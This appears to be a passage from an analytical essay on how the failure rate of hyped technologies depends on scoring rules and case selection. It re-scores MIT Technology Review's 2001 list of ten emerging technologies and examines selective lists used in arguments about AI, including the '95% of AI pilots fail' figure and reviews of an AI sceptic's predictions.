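- Hype requires either a place on the list, or a place on the list plus evidence from outside the magazine, no later than 2001, of heavy promotion to the public or to likely buyers.
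- The observation window closes either at the end of 2011 or in December 2026.
- Success means a product on sale, a market of at least $1 billion a year worldwide, or the specific promise fulfilled.

The other rules stay fixed. The technology is whatever the magazine's article described, which may be narrower than its heading. Free software counts as a product on sale, but a device available only in a research trial does not. The window replaces any deadline in the promise. Hedged promises count as firm ones, which is harsh on the magazine, but about half of the ten contain "could" or "hopes", and dropping them would leave too few to score.

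The $1 billion threshold is arbitrary, like the thresholds in Funk's sales figures for the same magazine's picks. Few of these technologies have an agreed sales total, so the market verdicts are estimates.

### Software and security

Data mining, which searches large collections of data for patterns, had the easiest promise to keep, and it passes every test in both years. In MIT Technology Review's *Data Mining*, the computer scientist Usama Fayyad hoped that the techniques would become a normal part of database systems. His company was already selling data mining as a service in 2000, and Microsoft and Oracle had built it into their databases well before 2011.

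MIT Technology Review's *Natural Language Processing* (2001) promised that people would be able to hold extended conversations with computers. Prototypes then could handle only narrow subjects, such as weather forecasts or local film times. By the end of 2011 people could dictate to a computer or ask a phone a question, but they still could not hold a long conversation with one. Extended conversation is now one of the main things AI offers, so the promise would be coded as a failure in 2011 but a success in 2026.

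"Untangling code" referred to aspect-oriented programming. Some jobs, such as keeping a record of everything a program does, require similar instructions in many places. An "aspect" lets a programmer write those instructions once and have software insert them wherever they belong. *Untangling Code* (Tristram, 2001) reported that AspectJ, a free tool for doing this in Java, had about 500 users. An engineer at one company estimated that it had cut a job from two programmer-weeks to four programmer-hours.

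AspectJ's developer, Gregor Kiczales, said that a major change in programming could take 30 years to win wide acceptance, and that building on Java should cut this by 15 or 20 years. That implies wide acceptance between 2011 and 2016. Many Java programmers now use aspects through popular frameworks, but often only for a few routine jobs and without writing any themselves. Whether that counts as wide acceptance depends on the definition. AspectJ definitely fails the market test, although that is an odd test for a free tool.

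Digital rights management (DRM) uses encryption to control who can play or copy a file. Fried described the goal as a scheme that lawful users would hardly notice but others would find hard to thwart. DRM soon looked like a flop. In the same month as the list, Manasse (2001) called DRM based on enforcement "moribund" in *Why Rights Management is Wrong*. MIT Technology Review's *The Death of Digital Rights Management?* later reported that a string of DRM companies had closed or changed hands within eight months, and that ContentGuard, the company in the 2001 article, had abandoned its content-publishing business. In *Turning Pirates into Distributors*, D'Agostino (2002) interviewed the DRM pioneer Ranjit Singh, who said the field still needed a standard to make different systems work together.

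The big film-streaming services rely on DRM in 2026, and most viewers never notice it. Pirated copies still circulate, so whether DRM is "difficult to thwart" depends on whether the coder considers ordinary viewers or professional pirates. In 2011 the promise fails, because in 2009 Apple had dropped copy protection from the music it sold. The market can't be coded in either year because people pay for the film, and nobody can say how much of the price is for the DRM.

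Biometrics was supposed to provide digital security by recognizing faces and other bodily traits, as fingerprint recognition had begun to do. According to Salon's *The curse of the biometric future* (2004), police in Tampa, Florida, ran a facial-recognition system called FaceIt in a nightlife district from 2001 to 2003, and a critic at the American Civil Liberties Union called such surveillance ineffective. By the end of 2011, few people logged in to anything with their faces, but unlocking a phone that way is now routine.

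Biometrics passes the market test in both years because fingerprint systems count. It is less clear that facial recognition alone passes in 2011. An analyst quoted in SPIE's *'Facing' potential threats with algorithms* put that market at $6.6 million in 2000, growing at 65% a year. At that rate it would first have exceeded $1 billion in 2011, but few markets grow that fast for eleven years.

### Hardware

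Regalado's *Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2001) described an experiment in which signals from about 90 of an owl monkey's neurons made a robot copy the monkey's arm movements. The neurobiologist Miguel Nicolelis predicted that, in the long run, such implants would let people control devices that restored lost movement or senses. MIT Technology Review's *The Power of Thought* (2008) reported that Nicolelis was still working with monkeys, one of which, in a laboratory on the other side of the world, had made a robot in Japan walk.

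People have since benefited. R&D World describes a trial in Shanghai in which a 38-year-old with a spinal cord injury received an implant on the surface of the brain and could soon hold a cup with a powered glove. Regalado had written that several obstacles remained before such devices were "more than just lab curiosities". The promise was clearly unmet in 2011 but is undecidable in 2026, because the patient has regained some movement, though only in a trial. Whether a product is on sale is also undecidable, because one trial does not rule out a sale elsewhere. The market is certainly below $1 billion.

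The magazine's article *Flexible Transistors* gave a deadline for its prediction. Cherie Kagan, a materials scientist at IBM, had made transistors from a hybrid material that could be printed onto plastic, and in less than a year had increased the mobility of electric charge through them about 10,000-fold. *Flexible Transistors* said that if all went well, the materials could be in cheap, flexible displays within five years. A later article in MIT Technology Review quoted a researcher who thought commercial use of organic semiconductors, a related approach, was "still several years off".

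Foldable phones, which have flexible screens, now earn far more than $1 billion a year. But they are expensive, and the transistors behind their screens are generally made of silicon or metal oxides rather than Kagan's hybrids. The 2001 article treated improved silicon as one route to flexible electronics, so the phones count towards a product and a market. The promise about Kagan's materials fails in both years. Companies had shown plastic e-readers by 2011, but it is unclear whether ordinary buyers could get one, so that entry is undecidable.

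Talbot (2001), in *Robot Design*, compared the robots of 2001 with the personal computers of 1980, "poised to break into the marketplace" in offices and as household products that would do tedious chores everywhere. In *A Robot in Every Home*, published in 2007, Bill Gates compared robotics with the computer business of 30 years before. By his comparison, robots were at the stage computers had reached in about 1977, which is earlier than Talbot had placed them. Specialised robots had a market of over $1 billion in 2011, but household robots were not everywhere. In 2026, robots for warehouses, surgery and vacuuming sell in large numbers, but most other household chores still need a person, and the promise that robots would do tedious chores everywhere is undecidable.

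In this article, microphotonics meant photonic crystals, tiny structures that control light precisely. The promise was that they could replace electronic switches and so keep the Internet from slowing to a standstill. MIT Technology Review's *The Microphotonics Revolution* (2000) had already told readers to get ready for an "all-optical Internet". Specialists could buy optical fibre containing photonic crystals well before 2011, so there was a product, but Internet traffic still depends on electronic routers, and the Internet did not slow to a standstill. Data centres now spend well over $1 billion a year on chips that send data as light, but most of these chips work without photonic crystals, so the 2026 market is undecidable.

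Microfluidic devices move tiny amounts of liquid through narrow channels. Fried's summary promised much faster and cheaper experiments and medical tests. The product test is nearly meaningless here because Sinclair, in *Small Wonder*, dates the first commercial "lab-on-a-chip" to September 1999, before the list appeared. Tran, in *Microfluidics*, writes that such systems have "redefined biology", which supports coding the technology as a success in 2026. The verdicts for 2011 are undecidable because the market verdict depends on whether a coder includes DNA-sequencing machines, which pass samples through small channels, and because microfluidics was then speeding up some kinds of test much more than others.

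| Entry | Product, 2011 | Product, 2026 | $1bn market, 2011 | $1bn market, 2026 | Promise, 2011 | Promise, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-machine interfaces | No | ? | No | No | No | ? |
| Flexible transistors | ? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Data mining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital rights management | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No | ? |
| Biometrics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
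| Natural language processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microphotonics | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No | No |
| Untangling code | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | ? |
| Robot design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? |
| Microfluidics | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes |

### Which entries were heavily promoted

Eight of the ten technologies pass the stricter hype rule. The evidence is strongest for biometrics. A marketing manager called it "the next now thing" in Machine Design's *Getting to Know You*, and Dukart (2000) wrote in *A nose by any other name* that a new generation of cell phones would recognise their owners' faces. The trade magazine Computer noted that proponents had "touted" data mining for several years. The business press had said since the late 1990s that speech would open up computers to millions more people. Promotion of robots began even earlier. Moravec conceded in *Rise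 of the Robots* that robotics had so far failed "rather completely" to match earlier predictions.

The evidence for the other four is thinner. Physics Today's *New Printing Technologies Raise Hopes for Cheap Plastic Electronics* (2001) imagined newspapers on reloadable plastic sheets. Fried mentioned numerous DRM schemes that companies were developing and marketing. Brown University's *Links to BCI articles* collects coverage of brain implants from 2000, including a BBC story, though much of it reports experiments rather than promoting the technology. Fitzgerald's *Making Every Nanoliter Count* called microfluidics "the new buzzword in biology", and Black's *Tiny Technology Promises Tremendous Profits* predicted that it would reach the market "in a big way" within three years. Fried, however, thought most people had never heard of microfluidics.

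Fried wrote the same about microphotonics, and the enthusiasm for it came mainly from MIT Technology Review itself, so it fails the stricter rule. Untangling code also fails, but only because of the cutoff date. Dr. Dobb's described the software world as "talking" about Kiczales's project, but in an interview from January 2002 or later, after the first full release of AspectJ.

### Twelve failure rates

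In each cell below, the lower figure counts undecidable entries as successes and the higher one counts them as failures.

| Hype rule | Window closes | No product on sale | No $1bn market | Promise unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any listing (10 entries) | End of 2011 | 10–20% | 40–60% | 70–90% |
| Any listing (10 entries) | December 2026 | 0–10% | 20–40% | 20–60% |
| Heavily promoted (8 entries) | End of 2011 | 13–25% | 25–50% | 75–88% |
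| Heavily promoted (8 entries) | December 2026 | 0–13% | 13–25% | 13–50% |

One list of ten technologies can therefore have a failure rate of 0% or 90%, depending on the rules.

The failure rate depends most on the definition of success. For all ten entries at the end of 2011, requiring a fulfilled promise rather than a product on sale raises the rate by 60 percentage points if undecidable entries count as successes, and by 70 if they count as failures. Almost anything that reaches a magazine's list of emerging technologies will lead to some product within ten years, and several of these already had.

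Extending the window to 2026 cuts the failure rate for promises by 50 or 30 percentage points, again depending on how the undecidable entries are counted. It changes the product test much less, because all but two entries clearly had a product in 2011.

Changing the hype rule never moves the rate by more than 15 points. It matters mostly for the market test, because it removes two entries, untangling code and microphotonics, that both lacked a large market in 2011. The heavily promoted technologies on this list did slightly better commercially than the full ten, but a difference that comes from two entries is weak evidence.

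Only data mining succeeds under every rule. Every technology except brain-machine interfaces clearly succeeds under at least one. Biometrics and natural language processing fail only on the 2011 promise. Flexible transistors change the most, since they had neither a clear product nor a large market in 2011 and now have both, but they still fail on the promise.

In *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies*, Pontin (2015), then the magazine's editor, defended its record. He wrote that it was more often "simply early" than wrong. His example was cancer genomics, which the magazine picked in 2011, when sequencing one patient's healthy and cancerous tissue cost $30,000. By 2015, sequencing a genome could cost as little as $1,000. The 2001 list partly supports his claim. Of the seven promises that had failed by the end of 2011, two have since come true, two have not, and three are undecidable.

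### Rotman's review and other possible verdicts

Rotman reviewed the list in 2021. 3M Health Information Systems' *10 breakthrough technologies 2021* (2021) summarises the magazine's look back, calling brain-machine interfaces and flexible transistors a bust and saying that data mining and natural language processing had clearly thrived. The summary covers only four entries, so its two busts don't establish a 50% failure rate for the list, just as Eden's twenty flops didn't establish a 100% failure rate for technology.

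The summary's verdicts on data mining and language match the ones here. Its other two verdicts depend on what is counted. It describes brain-machine interfaces as being in "pretty much" the same state as in 2001, which is fair if only products on the market count, but research has advanced. Grill (2026), introducing a review of the field, recalls that twenty years earlier no implanted human interface had used recordings from single neurons. The verdict that flexible transistors were a bust holds if only organic or hybrid materials count. That reading would raise the failure rate on the 2026 market test from 20–40% to 30–50%.

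Natural language processing is probably the most debatable success. Much of the 2001 article concerned MindNet, a Microsoft project that turned dictionary definitions into a network of linked concepts. Its leader, Karen Jensen, saw it as a first step towards computers that understood language. Today's chatbots can hold the promised conversations, but they learn from enormous quantities of text instead, so a coder who scored MindNet would record a failure.

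A strict coder could also reject microfluidics. Fried quotes the magazine's report that many observers expected it to do for biotechnology "what the transistor did for electronics", and few inventions could meet that standard. If this coder also scored MindNet and resolved every doubtful case against the magazine, they would count eight of the ten promises as still unfulfilled in 2026. A generous coder using the table above would count only two.

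Coders could also disagree about how to apply the stricter hype rule. Some would drop microfluidics because the general public had not heard of it, and others would restore microphotonics because of the excitement about optical networks in 2000.

### How little ten cases can establish

Suppose that everyone accepted one set of rules and that four of the ten technologies had failed. The Wilson method, a standard way of putting a margin of error on a proportion, gives

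(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.4 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 17% to 69%. Four failures in ten are therefore compatible with a world in which most such technologies succeed and with one in which most fail. If the true rate were 20%, a list of ten would still contain four or more failures about 12% of the time. If it were 65%, the list would contain four or fewer about 9% of the time.

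Scoring more lists would narrow the interval. At the same 40% failure rate, it would be about 31% to 50% for 100 technologies and about 34% to 46% for all 240 of the magazine's picks up to 2025. But scoring 240 promises properly is a lot of work, and the interval still wouldn't account for any disagreement about the rules.

It also assumes that the cases are independent, and these ten are not. Fried described video search as a combination of data mining, image recognition and language processing, so a single advance could help several entries at once. Faster chips and better machine learning did roughly that for biometrics and natural language processing, the two promises that went from failure to success after 2011. Ten correlated cases contain less information than ten independent ones, so the true margin of error is wider than the one the formula gives.

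## People who choose cases to fit their views on AI

Changing the rules alone moved the failure rate of one fixed list from 0% to 90%. Someone with strong views on AI can pick whichever rules give the rate that suits them. If they also pick the cases, they can get almost any rate while applying the rules strictly.

### Reference class tennis

Someone who doubts AI compares it with virtual reality, the metaverse and NFTs, and someone who believes in it responds by comparing it with steam power, electricity and the internet. Each list supports the view of the person who chose it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis".

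Yudkowsky describes three signs that people are choosing cases to fit their views. There are many possible classes, and each person in the argument has a favourite. The new case resembles the members of the class less than they resemble one another. And people cite the class to end the discussion, as if the outcome were bound to repeat. Yudkowsky adds that the members may not form a natural group, because someone may have picked them after the fact for sharing the outcome that the person citing them prefers. This criticism applies to Eden's list, since jetpacks and Beanie Babies have little in common except that Eden thought they disappointed.

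Yudkowsky understood Holden Karnofsky to expect advanced AI to be like Google Maps, which gives directions but does not drive the car. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would differ from Google Maps far more than Google Maps differs from Yelp, a guide to local businesses. A coder could turn this into a rough test by recording ten features of each technology, such as its customers and its need for new infrastructure. If members of the class share seven features on average but AI shares only three with them, the comparison is an analogy and the class's failure rate is a poor forecast for AI.

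The label doesn't refute anything by itself. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's definition already assumes the other person's comparison is a bad one.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to a related term, "the outside view". It originally meant reference class forecasting, but he found that people also used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by guesswork, and dismissing an idea because it sounded weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and argued that the shared term gave the other methods credibility that reference classes had earned in research. He wants people to drop the term and name the method they are using, so that others can ask which class they chose and why. Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead.

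*Multitudinous outside views* (2020), by the forecaster David Manheim, argues that every reference class depends on a theory of what matters. Manheim guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would compare AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that have not yet attracted much capital investment. Yudkowsky might instead compare it with the evolution of intelligence, but much faster. Hanson's choice (if Manheim is right about it) would make AI one more promising product, while Yudkowsky's would make it a new kind of mind, so choosing between the two classes already settles much of the argument.

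A technology can also stop belonging to a reference class. Cloud companies needed $360 billion of capital spending for AI in 2025 alone, according to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble*. AI therefore no longer belongs in a class of technologies that received little capital investment, even if it did in 2020.

Forecasters who stop comparing AI with anything and reason only from the details have no outside record to check their forecasts against. Kahneman's curriculum team knew every detail of its own project and still badly underestimated how long it would take. One of Yudkowsky's readers joked that arguing from the details is just another way to win at tennis. A commenter on Kokotajlo's proposal feared that people who gave up outside views would often replace them with something worse. Kokotajlo wants to keep reference classes and to stop people from presenting other methods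 as reference classes.

Manheim, like Kahneman, advises consulting several classes. A commenter on Manheim's post added that the classes shouldn't all get equal weight, because some fit badly and others overlap. A list of failed gadgets and a list of failed consumer electronics are nearly the same, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### Lists of disappointments

When reading a list of this kind, it helps to ask what the sampling frame was, which hyped successes are missing, who scored the outcomes, and what the author believes about AI.

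In 2009 Dan Tynan of InfoWorld, a magazine for people who run corporate computer systems, chose six technologies that companies had sold as cure-alls. *IT Snake Oil*, snydeq's summary on the forum Slashdot, says each was the "hype king" of its era and fell far short of its promises. Tynan relied on personal judgement rather than a defined list to choose the technologies, and also judged their outcomes. A hyped technology that worked, such as the web, could not qualify.

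Tynan included AI among the six because it had "yet to fully deliver on its promises". Anyone who uses this list to predict how AI will turn out is therefore relying partly on an old judgment of AI. Slashdot readers disputed that judgment. One pointed out that machines already read handwritten addresses on letters. Another said that AI never gets credit because people stop calling a technique AI once it works, which would remove the successes from the category and leave the failures.

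The same summary named cloud computing, virtualization (running several virtual computers on one machine) and tablets as the next contenders for the "hype crown". These three make a better sample than Tynan's six, because someone called them hyped before their outcomes were clear. At least one, cloud computing, became an enormous success.

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer, who is openly sceptical of AI, compares expectations of AI with movements that expected the world to be remade. Examples include the Jacobins of the French Revolution and the Xhosa who followed a prophecy and killed their cattle, which caused a famine. The list also includes the Human Genome Project, whose consequences deBoer calls "notoriously underwhelming". deBoer chose the cases without a sampling frame and was the only person to score them. Most of them are not technologies, and none is an expected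 transformation that actually happened.

deBoer does deal with the obvious missing success, the internet, by arguing that it matters less than people think. The evidence is a claim by the economist Ha-Joon Chang that the washing machine had a larger economic effect. That could be true, but a standard that the internet fails is one that almost any technology would fail. deBoer makes a better point about hindsight, which is that people who cite the internet's recovery from the dot-com crash forget the companies and the visions of the web that never recovered.

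Asking more people does not fix the selection problem. CIO, a magazine for technology managers, asked dozens of IT professionals, marketing experts and business owners to nominate overhyped technologies. Because it asked only for disappointments, its list, like Eden's, lacks the full set of hyped technologies needed as a denominator. Big data came first, and one of its critics was a vice president at a company that sold data-integration software. The article's introduction also named electric vehicles among technologies that had not lived up to their hype. Electric cars have since won a substantial market, so the verdict would now depend on which promise the coder scores.

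### Lists of wrong dismissals and needless alarms

People who expect a lot from AI have their own lists. Ruben's collection of dismissive remarks about television and penicillin, discussed earlier, has no frame either. Ruben picked the remarks, and the collection doesn't include correct dismissals, such as the many predictions that perpetual motion machines would never work.

CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from a European think tank, responds to comparisons of AI with NFTs and virtual reality by comparing it instead with the steam engine, electricity, the internet and smartphones, all of which succeeded. It then argues that AI differs even from these because it can do cognitive work, help improve itself and reach millions of users over existing networks. CFG believes that dismissive arguments underestimate AI. Its reasons may be good, but they are reasons to think AI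 is exceptional, and four chosen successes don't provide a base rate for how often hyped technologies succeed.

CFG's evidence also needed checking. CFG cited an MIT study that found scientists discovered 44% more materials with AI's help. In 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in that study's data.

People also use lists of needless alarms to argue that AI's dangers are exaggerated. One such argument that circulated online relied mainly on coffee. People once feared coffee, it turned out to be safe, and so AI would be too. The same person chose this single case and judged its outcome. The argument left out alarms that proved right and dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

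Even scoring the coffee house alarm as false was doubtful. Kings and queens had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organise in them before England's Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right* rechecks other alarms that people usually call false. Such rechecks need rules too, since a generous coder can find some truth in almost any warning.

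Some alarms were plainly false. Luu recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in the 1960s that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's food production then rose so fast that people ate more even as the population doubled.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) comes closer to a proper selection rule. It covers technological scares that caught on with the public, and dates the earliest to just after the First World War. It excludes the older "coal question", the fear that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, because intellectuals discussed it but the public hardly noticed. This is like requiring a minimum level of promotion before a technology counts as hyped. A coder can apply the rule without knowing whether an alarm was justified, as long as they also include the alarms that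 came true.

### How much a chosen example proves

The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, was baffled by the coffee argument. He reasoned that everyone already knows some fears were groundless, so one more example should change nobody's mind. He compared the argument to claiming that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war, someone looking for points in Russia's favour is sure to find one. The tanks are therefore almost no evidence if the speaker went looking for such a point, though they would be slight evidence if the speaker had come across them by chance.

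The same reasoning works with numbers. Suppose that the failure rate for hyped technologies is either 20% or 80%, and we want to know which. Somebody examines k technologies and reports one failure if they find any. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

where f is the failure rate.

| Technologies examined | Chance of finding a failure if 20% fail | Chance if 80% fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
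| 1 | 20% | 80% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 67% | Almost 100% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | 1.01 |

A randomly chosen technology is four times as likely to be a failure if the failure rate is 80% as it is if the rate is 20%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore, after seeing one such failure, put the chance of the higher rate at 80%. If someone else had examined twenty technologies and chosen to report only a failure, that chance would barely rise above 50%.

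A longer list has the same weakness. Among 200 hyped technologies, there would be 40 failures at a 20% failure rate and 160 at an 80% rate, so a determined sceptic could name twenty failures in either case. It would be more informative if the sceptic searched all 200 and found only three failures.

Alexander admits that people on his own side do this too. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this was a useful warning to people who say superintelligent AI is impossible, but then noticed that it has the same form as the coffee argument. The example shows that a confident dismissal can be wrong, which hardly anyone denies. Alexander asked readers to point out similar arguments in future posts.

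### Entering generative AI as a failure

A sceptic may also include AI itself in the list of technologies used to predict how AI will turn out. A February 2026 essay in American Affairs could be used to support its inclusion, since it called the large language model industry not economically viable. OpenAI had spent $2.25 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, and only 3% of the people using ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot paid for them. The essay compared OpenAI with Uber, which lost $33 billion and, according to the essay, had no path to profit in its first fourteen years.

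Someone who recorded generative AI as a failure based on these figures would be ignoring OpenAI's forecast, which the essay also reproduces. OpenAI forecast heavy losses until about 2029 and a profit in 2030, so it had told people to expect a loss in 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even a five-year window would not end until November 2027, and until then the case is censored. Uber has since become profitable, which makes it a poor example of a company that could never make a profit.

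The most quoted figure for such a row is that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, and spread after Fortune (2025) covered it that August. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, linked it to a fall in technology shares that week. Journalists gave different accounts of what the successful 5% had achieved.

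| Account | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| Fortune | Rapid growth in revenue |
| Kahn | Any discernible saving or extra profit |
| BigDATAwire | Getting past the testing phase and earning millions |

The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) went back to the report and found that a project counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months. The report defined neither "marked" nor "sustained". A project that broke even counted as a failure, as did one on course to make money the following year.

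The denominator was a bigger problem. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was

1 − 5/20 = 75%

Other figures from the report also conflict with the 95% failure rate. Kahn writes that tools bought from outside suppliers succeeded 67% of the time and tools built in-house succeeded a third as often, or about 22%. Any mix of the two would succeed at least 22% of the time, so the overall success rate can't be 5% unless that figure measures something else.

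The sample was also small. Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report itself, and thinks the 5% came from the interviews alone. If so, there would be two or three successes among about ten organisations with pilots, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 60%.

The report recommended "agentic" AI systems, which can carry out tasks by themselves, and named NANDA's own project as a way forward. Wiblin notes that all four authors were developing or selling such systems. Kahn also thought that NANDA might have an incentive to find fault with current methods, but saw no sign that this incentive had skewed the results.

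Wiblin's episode and its written introduction also use different denominators for the same finding. The introduction claims that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT. In the episode, Wiblin says that staff at over 90% of companies did, which could be true even if most employees never used the tools.

A failure rate of 75% is still high. Other surveys that Kahn cites found that 88% of AI pilots did not reach production (Capgemini, 2023) and that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots (S&P Global, 2025). But those pilots mostly ran on models that are now far out of date. More than a billion people use AI in late 2026, so the pilots don't justify listing AI as a failure of adoption or ability. Whether it will deliver what investors were promised is still unsettled.

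### Checking a sceptic's forecasts

In 2026 Dan Luu, who had graded Kurzweil harshly, wrote about Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster Luu describes as the most widely cited AI sceptic they had come across. Luu began by disclosing possible biases. Luu had found famous futurists generally wrong, but had written since 2015 that people underestimated AI's ability to replace workers. Luu had no special financial interest in AI companies beyond index funds and some small early investments.

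Luu found Zitron's predictions generally wrong. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million users. Zitron also saw no realistic buyer for the coding company Cursor, which later sold for $60 billion.

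The review began with a list of Zitron's supposedly failed predictions, posted by a member of a Reddit forum for people who want AI to advance faster. Luu suspected that the selection was biased. One entry said Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction had not failed.

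To avoid relying on the Reddit list, Luu asked ChatGPT for a selection of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and checked the posts it linked to. This was better than using an opponent's selection, but it wasn't neutral, since OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is the subject of several of the predictions. Checking every post Zitron wrote in a fixed period would have been safer.

Luu also left out predictions that were almost certain to come true, including the one about OpenAI. This is reasonable, because a forecaster can inflate a score with easy predictions, but leaving them out can change the result a lot. If 2 of 20 serious predictions came true, the score is 10%. Adding ten safe predictions that all came true raises it to 12 of 30, or 40%. The scorer should publish both figures.

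Luu was again the only grader, wrote with obvious exasperation, and expected the post to contain errors. Luu thought a team rating the predictions independently would do better, but doubted anyone would want the job.

A sceptic's bad record doesn't make the optimists right, just as, Luu points out, futurists who promised too much don't make Zitron any less wrong. Zitron's predictions are evidence about how far to trust Zitron. Judging AI sceptics in general would require a full set of sceptics, including the careful ones who attract less attention.

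### Motive and error

Someone with strong views on AI may still produce a sound list. If a sceptic scores every entry on a list that a magazine published in 2001, and anyone can check the verdicts, the sceptic's opinion of AI does not change the failure rate. People without strong views can also produce a misleading list. CIO's panel did so by answering a one-sided question, and anyone can do so by forgetting the cases that left no trace.

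A reader who knows a writer's motive knows where to look for mistakes, but still has to find one. Zitron estimated Anthropic's revenue for 2025 and suggested that something was wrong with the company's figures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, examined the spreadsheet and found that it left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. The company's figures made sense once Lee corrected the dates. Lee did not need to know what Zitron thought about AI to find these errors, and the correction would have been just as good if it had come from an Anthropic employee.

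The 95% figure is wrong for the same kind of reason. Its denominator includes organisations that never ran a pilot. The authors' commercial interests might explain why nobody on the team questioned the figure, but if they had calculated it correctly, those interests would have been a reason to check the data, not to reject the result.

An author's motive matters most when nobody can check how the cases were chosen. A reader who sees only twenty flops has to guess how many successes the author left out, and it makes sense to guess higher if the author set out to prove that AI is overhyped.

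### Safeguards

Three precautions would catch most motivated selection, and each has a different gap.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A codebook published before scoring | Changes to the rules after the results are known | A frame that leaves out successes |
| Blind coding | Harsher scoring of claims the coder dislikes | Missing cases, and cases the coder recognises |
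| A list agreed by opponents | Cases chosen for their outcomes | Cases that neither side thinks of |

With a codebook, NANDA's team would have had to define "marked" and "sustained" and say whether organisations without a pilot belonged in the denominator. The codebook would also have specified in advance which of Zitron's predictions were too safe to count. A codebook only works if other people can check when it was written, because otherwise an author could write the rules after seeing the cases.

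For blind coding, someone could mix Zitron's predictions with an optimist's, remove the forecasters' names and rewrite all the predictions in plain language, so that raters do not know whose they are. The rewriting matters because Zitron swears a lot and would be easy to recognise. Raters would still know what has happened to famous companies, but they could no longer be stricter with one forecaster than with another.

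A list that a sceptic and an enthusiast agree on needs the most care, because its failure rate can depend on how many cases each was allowed to contribute. If the sceptic contributes twenty flops and the enthusiast twenty successes, the failure rate is 50% whatever the true rate is. They should instead agree on a sampling frame, such as every entry on a certain magazine's lists between two dates. Each could write down several frames they would accept, and they could draw one at random from those they both wrote down.

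The sceptic and the enthusiast can then score the cases separately. If the sceptic finds 26 failures among 40 technologies and the enthusiast finds 18, they should publish a failure rate of 45% to 65% and list the cases they disputed. The range shows how much their views affect the scoring once neither controls the selection. It can't reveal a bias they share. For example, two people who both write about computers may agree on a frame that contains no farm machinery, medicines or building materials.
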